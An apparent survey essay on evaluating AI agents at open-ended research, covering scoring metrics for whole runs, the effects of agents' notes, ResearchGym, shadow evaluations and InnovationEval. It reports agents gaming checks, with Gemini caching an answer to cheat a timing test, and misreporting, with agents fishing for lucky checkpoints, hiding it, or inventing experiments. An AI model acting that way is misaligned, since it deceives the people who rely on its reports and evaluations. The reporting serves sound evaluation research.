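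METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two kinds of work that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade, and also scored philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on a similar task, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

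The results for designing evaluations are less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being worth using, but the article doesn't define the bar. The ratings suggest that models are improving, so the lack of a useful evaluation doesn't show that they have stalled.

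Neither task involves a long wait. Someone can read a philosophical argument in minutes, but no program can confirm that a rating of it is right. The article suggests that models might do worse on such tasks because companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. This method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A model may therefore judge arguments poorly because its training gave it little reliable practice, even if it could handle delayed feedback well.

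Judgment is itself difficult to measure. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that disagrees with an answer may have poor judgment, or it may have noticed something the researchers missed. Only doing the research could settle which is true, and most proposals will never be carried out.

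### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

A result from September 2026 makes it hard to believe that agents struggle with long projects in general, as the evidence so far might suggest. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Together, the agents worked for about 880,000 hours, or a century. A computer has checked the proof.

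Mathematics suits this way of working because an agent can check the steps of a proof without running an experiment. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check each step and will give the same answer every time. Once an agent has proved a step, thousands of others can build on it without repeating the work. A theorem also stays true when it is used in a larger proof, unlike the result of a pilot, which may not hold in a larger experiment.

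Agents still get delayed feedback on their choice of approach. A hundred correct steps may lead nowhere, and this may not become clear until someone tries to complete the proof. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore evidence that large groups of agents can work through a long problem even when nobody knows at the start which approach will work. It is disputed, however, how much of the approach came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

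In a field that depends on experiments, the same 10,000 agents would have to wait for results. If each training run took three days, they would have only one round of results after 88 hours. They could prepare that round well by searching the literature, testing the code and arguing about which experiments to run. With enough hardware, they could also run thousands of experiments at once. But they could not use the results to plan a second round until the three days had passed.

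They would also get many false positives. Suppose they test 10,000 useless ideas, and 5% of them appear to work by chance. After the first three days, 500 ideas look promising. Repeating those experiments leaves about 25 after six days, and a third round leaves about one after nine. With enough machines and time, repetition can therefore remove most of the lucky results. But if the agents are measuring the wrong thing, as the researcher in the sparse-attention project was, every round will repeat the mistake.

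## Failed attempts

Most experiments in a research project fail, but benchmarks rarely take those failures into account. According to *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), most benchmarks for research agents score one stage of the work, one experiment, or the final product of a run. Suppose two agents each work on a task for twenty rounds and finish with a score of 0.60. One reaches 0.60 in its first round and never improves. The other scores 0.10 for five rounds and 0.30 for the next five, then reaches 0.60 with its third approach. The final scores don't show that the second agent recovered from two bad ideas, although long projects depend heavily on recovery because researchers are seldom right at the first attempt.

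A researcher learns from a failed experiment where not to look. If ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a day to test, a researcher who remembers the failures needs 5.5 days on average to find it, while one who forgets them and picks at random each day needs ten. Failures can also lead to a better question. In the sparse-attention project, two failed repairs led the researcher to restore full attention in three layers, and the result suggested the question she ended up studying.

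Best-of-k evaluation gives an agent k separate attempts at a task and reports only the best one, leaving out the failures. In each attempt, the agent cannot use what it learned in the others.

### Scoring the whole run

*Beyond Final Scores*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most detailed study of what happens between the start of a run and its final score. Seven models each attempted AutoLab's 36 tasks three times, for 756 runs in total. The whole study, including further experiments on experience and harnesses, cost about $100,000 in model use. In the main comparison, all the models used the same harness, Claude Code. After each change, the agent had to save a version of its code and record in a journal what it had tried. The researchers used the verifier's scores for the saved versions to calculate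 three measures, each between 0 and 1.

Solution framing measures how quickly the agent's choice of direction leads to a good solution. If hᵢ is the best score up to version i, then:

solution framing = ⅓ × (average of h₁ to h₅ + average of h₆ to h₁₀ + average of h₁₁ to h₂₀)

If a run is shorter, its best score so far counts for each remaining round. The agent that reached 0.60 in the first round gets 0.60, while the one that recovered from two bad ideas gets (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

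Execution measures whether the agent turns its ideas into working code:

execution = average of gᵢ × d(nᵢ)

Here gᵢ is 1 if version i runs and passes any test of correctness, and 0 otherwise. nᵢ is the number of failed builds before that version, and d is a discount equal to 1 for no failed builds, 0.85 for one, 0.70 for two, 0.60 for three and 0.50 for four or more. If six of an agent's ten versions work immediately, two work after one failed build and two never work, the agent scores (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.85) ÷ 10 = 0.77.

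Feedback control measures whether the agent keeps its gains and recovers from its losses:

feedback control = ½ × retention + ½ × recovery

Retention is the final score divided by the highest score of the run. To calculate recovery, the researchers take each drop of more than 0.01, divide the share of the loss that the agent regained by the number of versions it needed, and average the results. For example, if a score falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and is back at 0.50 two versions later, recovery is 0.5. If that agent also finishes at its highest score, its feedback control score is 0.75. Testing extra candidates between saved versions reduces the recovery credit by up to half. If the score never drops, feedback control equals retention.

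### Similar scores, different runs

The results for four of the seven models show how much a final score can hide:

| Model | Average score | Best of three | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
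| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same average score and identical solution framing, but they worked very differently. Gemini produced only about 2.5 scored versions per run, and the first already reached 84% of the run's best score. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best score and improved over about ten versions. Its code almost always built without errors, whereas Gemini had build errors in 17.6% of rounds.

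Gemini's feedback control score is higher than GPT-5.5's, but this is misleading. When Gemini's task score dropped, it earned a recovery credit of 0.32, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.5. It scored higher overall because it produced so few versions that it seldom had a drop to recover from. *Beyond Final Scores* acknowledges this weakness in the metric, which also affects LongCat-2.0's top score. An agent that stops after its first success can get a perfect 1 without facing a setback.

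The seven tasks that involve developing AI models are the closest to AI research. On these tasks, the agents had their highest average score for execution, 0.985, and their lowest for feedback control, 0.743. Their code ran, but they had trouble keeping improvements. Random variation may be part of the reason, because a model trained twice with different seeds can easily differ by more than 0.01.

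An agent can regain a lost score without returning to an idea it had dropped. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same seven Kaggle competitions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered from 89% of its setbacks, compared with 79% for the top group of people. But it returned to an abandoned approach in only one of the 658 versions where it could have. At the top group's rate, it would have done so in about 60. When people in the top group went back, 78% of the time they ended up with a better score than that of the version they had returned to.

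The comparison is weak evidence about current agents. Codex ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini and had 12 hours, while people developed their solutions over days or weeks. A single run also produced 60% of Codex's recorded edits. The comparison still shows that an agent can recover its score almost every time by adjusting its current solution, without reconsidering anything it has abandoned.

### Typical and best runs

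The strongest and weakest models in *Beyond Final Scores* differed by 0.237 in their average score over three runs, but by only 0.122 in their best score. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less reliably. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, averaged 0.587 and had a best score of 0.729, close to Gemini's 0.750.

Part of this inconsistency comes from the harness. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 when it used its developer's harness, but the best scores of the models tested hardly depended on the harness.

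Newer models may be more consistent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific coding tasks from September, Gemini both succeeded and failed within three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, whereas Astra did so on only eight. This count alone doesn't show which model is better, because a model that always fails is also consistent.

The Meituan team also looked for new methods in 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, and the researchers checked the ones it had labelled novel and confirmed only three. In one, Kimi predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the picture move and shifting them accordingly. Another 111 solutions combined several known techniques, and 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring.

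The low number is partly a result of the tasks, which reward a high score whether or not the method is new. The selection of solutions also matters, because any original idea that came second or failed would be in one of the 504 runs that nobody classified.

### What agents learn from earlier work

The researchers tested whether agents benefit from their own experience by stopping runs near the midpoint and continuing each in two ways. One agent kept its memory, while the other received the same code without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. The researchers then compared the next version each agent saved.

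Across 32 tasks, experience improved this version for six of the seven models, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi scored 0.013 lower with memory because a few of its versions were incomplete and received zero. On a number-sorting task, GPT-5.5 had already learned that one common method scored poorly, but the copy without memory immediately returned to it.

Some of the benefit may come from knowing the code, since an agent without memory first has to work out what the program does. The test also covers only one further version, and with more time the second agent might have rediscovered what it had lost.

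A second experiment tested whether lessons carry over to other tasks. Each model wrote a short file about what had worked and failed in its best run on one task, then used the file on other tasks in the same category. There were 19 such tasks, with three runs each. The lessons raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093, the most of any model, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

The lessons seem to have helped DeepSeek mainly by preventing scores of zero. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. If those 13 runs had scored about 0.41 each and nothing else had changed, that would account for the whole gain.

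DeepSeek wrote one of its lesson files after failing to choose training data that made a small model follow instructions better. An early attempt scored 0.52 on a 50-question test, compared with 0.48 for the original model. The standard error was 0.07, so the difference could easily have been luck, but DeepSeek spent six rounds trying to repeat it. When it then used the full test of 541 questions, none of its trained models beat the original. In the file, DeepSeek recommends measuring random variation before trusting a result. With this file, its average on a very different task, running a language model as an online service, rose by 0.26.

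Other lessons did harm. Opus 4.7 had learned to save results for reuse, and spent six rounds trying this on a task where almost every input was new. Gemini learned to cheat on a task to speed up calculating a digital fingerprint, by storing the answer during the warm-up and returning it during the timed test. This raised its best score by 0.62 without making the calculation any faster. Setting that gain to zero lowers the average change in Gemini's best scores over the 19 tasks from +0.003 to about −0.03.

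### How notes preserve mistakes

An agent's notes can also lead it to reject a good idea. On a cryptographic calculation, DeepSeek had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and given up on it. The agent that kept the memory of this attempt stayed with the weaker algorithm. The copy without memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and got a better score. The first attempt had shown only that one implementation was slow, but the agent had rejected the algorithm because of it.

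*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such mistakes are common. An agent may take a hundred actions in a run and learn only whether the whole run succeeded, so it has to guess which actions mattered. The researchers examined 355 cases in which agents with notes failed at tasks they had always solved without notes. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of these failures to a note, most often one that was wrong. The rest may be due to chance, since agents sometimes fail at tasks they usually solve.

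The lessons of failed runs are worth keeping. On two of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks, a crafting game and simulated science experiments, notes from failed runs helped agents more than notes from successful ones, and both together helped most. However, notes from failures alone also caused the most new failures. Agents using them failed at 9.3% of the crafting tasks they could otherwise solve. The rate fell to 7.1% when each note linked to the record of its run, because agents could check what had happened.

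The Meituan team gave three models either a list of lessons or all the files from an earlier task. The lessons raised their average scores by 0.035, and the files lowered them by 0.007. This result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, though the two seem opposed. Lee and colleagues' agents started with short lessons and opened the full record only when they had a reason to, such as a failed action or two notes that disagreed. The agents that received only files had to work out for themselves what was worth reading.

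An agent's wrong notes can persist for a long time. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent had written in its notes that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. After 30 hours of experience, it was among the worst builders in its group. When the researchers erased this belief from an identical copy's notes, that copy built significantly taller towers.

A note can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which one control reverses between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level, though each later corrected it. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the histories of real software projects, the most common problem was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program. It was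 less common for agents to keep following a note after seeing evidence against it.

This last result is encouraging, but in these tests an agent that doubts a note can try the opposite within minutes. If checking a note takes a three-day training run, the agent has good reason to trust it and spend the time on something else, so a wrong conclusion may last until the end of the project.

### Research problems with the answer removed

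AutoLab's tasks start with a deliberately weak program, so almost any sensible idea improves the score. Improvement is much harder in *ResearchGym*, from February 2026, which uses five papers that received awards or prominent places at AI conferences in 2025. The agent gets each paper's data, scoring code and the older methods used for comparison, but not the paper's own method. It has to invent something that beats the older methods.

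The main agent ran GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It had three runs per paper, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. It beat the strongest older method in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the 39 smaller tasks the papers were divided into.

The problem was to explain which parts of a time series, such as a patient's heart rate over several hours, lead a model to its prediction. The successful run also beat the published method on the main measure, scoring 0.589 compared with the paper's 0.463. On a second measure, the agent's best result was 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the older method's 0.573.

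The agent's best runs scored far higher than its typical runs. On a problem about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, its best run reached 80.4% accuracy, while its average was 30.8%. Even the best run fell short of the 86.8% reached by the older method that came with the task.

In more than 20 runs on this problem, every method the agents proposed was a version of the same basic recipe under a different name. The agents had no reason to avoid it because none of them knew what the others had tried.

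In another test, the agent received a short description of the missing method. On the two problems where it fully implemented the method, it still scored below the older methods. On a third, the part of its program meant to generate artificial training data never produced any, and the agent trained without it. There was only one such run per problem, but the results suggest that carrying out an idea was at least as hard for GPT-5 as coming up with one.

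An agent can't learn from a failure that it doesn't notice. In a run with Claude Opus 4.5, a training job crashed, and its log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log six times that evening, hours after the crash, and saw that the timestamp had not changed, but assumed that the output was delayed.

These models are now about a year old or more, so a success rate of 1 in 15 is a poor guide to current agents. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in October on another task that covers the whole cycle of ideas and experiments. The agents had to improve a small language model and its harness, with a budget of $500 per benchmark. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all five benchmarks. It raised the system's score from 17.7% to 50.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and from 31.7% to 97.8% on competition mathematics.

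These gains are large, but beating a basic starting system is easier than beating the best published method. The results show that current agents can carry out a full cycle of research and improve on the system they were given. It is not known how often they would beat the older methods in *ResearchGym*.

### Failure without a score

Solution framing, execution and feedback control all depend on a verifier that can score every saved version. If the verifier scores a version incorrectly, the measures can reward the wrong behavior. In the second week of the sparse-attention project, a bug gave the model the word it was supposed to predict. Suppose a verifier had not detected the bug and had given that version 0.80 and the repaired version 0.60. Solution framing would still count the 0.80 because it uses the best score so far. In the formula for feedback control, the repair would count as a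 loss that the researcher never recovered. If she finished at 0.60, retention would be 0.75 and recovery 0, for a total of 0.375, whereas she could have scored 1 by leaving the bug in place.

The formula also rewards giving up quickly. If a change lowers the score and the agent undoes it in the next version, the agent gets full recovery credit. If it instead spends four versions working on the change and ends up with a higher score than before, it gets at most a quarter of that credit. Undoing the change is often sensible in a task that lasts a few hours, but in a long project, some of the best ideas start out worse than the method they eventually replace.

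The measures are still useful where the verifier is sound. Anyone can recalculate them, and they help locate a model's weaknesses without relying on a judge's opinion. But many research questions have no intermediate score, so someone has to read what the agent did.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in 800 runs on 100 tasks taken from published research in seven fields. Seventy of the tasks have no score for the agent to improve. Experts read complete records of the work and identified 45 recurring kinds of failure. An AI agent then looked for these failures in all the runs and had access to the code, data and logs as well as the final reports.

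This agent's labels agreed with the experts' at 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that read only the transcript scored 0.53. Access to the files helps because some failures can't be seen in the text, such as a reported result that the code never produced.

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is that they don't check their conclusions against their results and revise them. The finding fits the evidence on misleading notes, but it depends partly on judgments about how an agent thinks. The experts found it harder to agree on these judgments than on errors visible in a file. A reader of the records can see that an agent dropped an idea after one bad result, but often can't tell whether the idea would have worked with better code.

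## Choosing and changing hypotheses

Researchers who have spent months on a question are often the best judges of whether an agent working on it was right to drop an idea. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the original study without seeing it.

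### What a fixed metric can't test

Designers can't define a score until someone has chosen the question. If one agent studies which layers of a language model need full attention and another looks for a more compact way to store earlier words, no common score shows which chose the better question. That judgment depends on what other researchers can do with the answers, which may take years to find out. When designers set a metric, such as average prediction error in the sparse-attention task, they also decide for the agent what evidence would settle the question.

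Starting over is also hard to test because an agent in an optimisation task can try a new approach and go back to its old solution if the score drops. A researcher with a nearly finished paper about a weak result has to decide without such a score whether to finish it or start a project that may never work, and the longer she waits, the less time she has for the new project.

*ResearchGym* lets agents choose their own hypotheses but keeps the original papers' metrics. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a November benchmark of 25 machine learning problems, agents also devise their own experiments and metrics. They have 12 hours and access to H100s. All five models tested fell short of the target.

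### Blind peer review

Conferences already use blind peer review to judge work that has no score. Reviewers read a paper without knowing who wrote it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. At least two companies have put AI-written papers through this process.

AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller and usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. One manuscript scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

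Intology reported a more impressive result for its system Zochi. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted Zochi's paper for its main proceedings in 2025. The paper presents a way to make language models break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. However, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers, so the acceptance is poor evidence of how Zochi itself handles criticism.

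Review decisions are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures would hold if, for example, each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 papers were accepted by both. A paper that one committee accepted would then have a 50% chance with the other, compared with 25% for the average submission. Acceptance is therefore only weak evidence of a single paper's quality.

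An accepted paper is even weaker evidence when nobody knows how many others were rejected. Suppose a company submits 20 poor papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance. There is an 88% chance that at least one gets in, and the company can announce it without mentioning the others. This is best-of-k with an undisclosed k. AI Scientist-v2 had one of its three submitted papers accepted, which is more informative than an acceptance reported alone, but three papers is still a very small sample.

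Reviewers who see only the finished paper may also miss invented results. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) summarizes a test in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments they had never run.

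### The two shadow evaluations

In shadow evaluations, someone who has already tried to answer the research question judges the agent's work, in place of an overworked reviewer. Because the original paper isn't public, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The agent still receives the question, so the evaluation tests how it chooses hypotheses and evidence but not how it chooses a topic.

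One of the two questions was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality through its weights. If a developer fine-tunes a model on cheerful text and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, the difference is a direction in which to move the weights to make the model more cheerful. If such directions are independent, like coordinates, a developer could adjust one trait without disturbing the others. The agent had to find a method for making these changes, test whether the traits were independent, and check whether the changes affected behavior it had not trained. Kirgis and colleagues call this the Personas paper.

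The other question concerned models such as TabPFN, which predict a missing column in a table from a set of example rows. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will need to return. If the mix of patients changes, the predictions can get worse without the hospital noticing until it learns the true outcomes. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes in the data. The detector also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

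The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs, and full internet access. It could delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper, and the agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

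The two agents originally had five days. Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth after both handed in drafts that their own referee had rated "Weak Reject". They also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise left the agents to work alone.

### Scores and reviews

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper. Both used the NeurIPS review form:

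| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

An overall 2 means "Reject" and a 1 means "Strong Reject".

Africa objected most to the choice of evidence. The agent had picked five traits, such as formal, cheerful and verbose, without a principled reason. To measure a trait, it mainly counted how many of the model's words appeared on a list for that trait. Africa called this potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. By the paper's own account, changing the weights worked no better in a fair comparison than an existing method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

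In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen compared this to proof by example. If one plausible signal in ten were useful, an agent that tried six would find no useful signal 53% of the time (0.9^6). The paper also proposed a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. It beat two published detectors on artificial data, with an AUROC of 0.76, but reached only 0.60 on real data. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a harmful change higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

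The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines, and retrieved reviews by email. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also found one result interesting: a model trained to adopt the style of a misbehaving AI didn't start to misbehave more broadly.

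Both agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### How the agents spent the six days

After pilot runs in which agents settled on an approach too early, Kirgis and colleagues added a rule against writing the paper in the first 48 hours. A subagent could lift the rule if it judged that the agent had explored enough.

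The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after about five. It had meant to compare three methods, but the first gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two. It also gave up on showing that changing a trait affects untrained behavior after an early test found no effect. It then focused on confirming that negative result on larger models. After its referee returned a score of 3 out of 10, it ran stronger experiments, including the comparison that overturned its main claim. It tried a new method only on the extra day, in a nine-hour run on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent reported this and stopped.

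The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours. It then set out to argue that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist, and never changed its approach again, although it had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in another "Weak Reject".

Kirgis and colleagues think both agents rejected good hypotheses because of small, weak experiments. Because the agents began with their most ambitious idea and worked down, each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. This explanation fits the Personas run well. In the TabPFN run, the hasty rejections may have been correct, since Nguyen says in the review, from experience, that the signals the agent tried don't work. In that case, repeating the six tests with more data would have achieved little, and the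 agent needed a seventh idea, which it had four days to look for.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and attribute the failures to five weaknesses.

The agents didn't recognize how far their work was from publishable. Both relied heavily on hand-picked or artificial data, and the TabPFN agent used data with real changes only in its last experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

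When a reviewer challenged the basis of a paper, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat. The Personas agent's own referee eventually complained about 40 lines of hedging in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers. Africa noticed during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

**Backtracking.** The agents often reran an experiment or adjusted a method, but neither abandoned its project and started over. They could have done so by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They used subagents constantly for other jobs but rarely for this.

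**Awareness of resources.** The Personas agent spent just over a third of its budget for model use, and the TabPFN agent about 41%. One of them declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how long work takes come from human writing, and so don't account for a model's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

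The agents showed instruction drift, acknowledging the rules early on and later ignoring them. Each had one $60 review available from the best outside tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them.

These categories overlap. An agent that stops with money left may be unaware of its budget or not see that the paper needs more work. The page limit is much easier to interpret because checking it only requires counting pages.

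### A second model and harness

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to test whether OpenClaw had caused the problem. If the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it with a new review of its paper.

This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of those two days trying different hypotheses, and began testing one on a larger scale only when little money remained. With a few hundred dollars left for writing, it produced a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices. It did find and use a dataset with real changes, which the first agent had hardly done, and it honestly reported a negative result.

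Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the run reproduced nearly all of the failure modes. The final product was similar, with weak experiments and no new contribution. But the agent kept exploring for most of its budget, while the Opus agent had stopped after 14 hours, so settling too early can't fully explain why both failed.

### Objections

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the same question in their own way, so they may have been biased. Africa's review shows that this worry is reasonable. In a side comment marked as not for the official review, Africa complains that the agent's paper "misses the point" of the original one. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were so poor that a different grader would probably not have accepted them either. The agents' own referees support this, since they made many of the same criticisms without knowing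 the original papers. The TabPFN agent's referee, for example, wrote that six failed statistics don't prove the approach has no advantage. But knowing that an AI wrote a paper could easily change finer judgments, such as whether it is a borderline rejection or a borderline acceptance.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Both were chosen to represent work at a top conference, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

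The harness may also have caused some of the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of what they remembered with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both agents still failed in the same ways, and that the Codex run didn't do much better. An outside expert in a *Nature* news story, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), thought that a harness with stricter controls would solve some of the problems. It would surely solve the page limit problem, since a short program could enforce the limit. A program could also keep an agent from writing before hour 48, but it couldn't make the agent use those hours well.

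Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve the harness by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the agents did in their research.

The task also required a paper, so an agent had to write one even if it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result, but argue that a human researcher would have changed course while there was still time. A future version of the task could accept a short report that the project had failed, which would make it clearer whether an agent that submits a weak paper believes in it or is only following instructions.

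Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They disclose this because it could have influenced their choice of questions, the study's design and their reading of the logs. To limit the effect, they worked with people who held other views, collected predictions in advance, and published the reviews and most of the other material. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, which is not especially pessimistic. Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the team, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like to include critics as partners in future evaluations.

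### InnovationEval

Epoch AI avoided needing expert graders by choosing a paper whose result is a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents first results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The published method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

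Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement over that method each model achieved.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% in a comparison at similar training times. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it knew. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

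Both agents exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation made their methods look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of them matched the original SDPO.

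InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations agree that agents from mid-2026 couldn't produce research comparable to a good human paper. But Kirgis and colleagues found honest reports and capable engineering, while Owen and Bye found misleading reports and conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. InnovationEval has a score to raise, so an agent can benefit from looking for lucky runs. In a shadow evaluation, an inflated claim has to get past a referee, and the main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents. Matching SDPO also requires an implementation that works as well as the experts' own, whereas the engineering in a shadow evaluation can count as successful if the experiments run.

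Kirgis and colleagues didn't use Fable 5 as their main model because, they report, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Its failure in InnovationEval may partly reflect those limits.

### Evidence on newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. No results seem to be public yet, and those models are no longer the newest. Several other tests give a rough idea of what to expect.

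A web page of notes titled *METR* reports that, in one test on an unpublished machine learning task, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. It includes an estimate that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same insights. It also lists weaknesses much like those in the shadow evaluations: the model was bad at telling good ideas from poor ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. In June, METR judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

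Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still didn't meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

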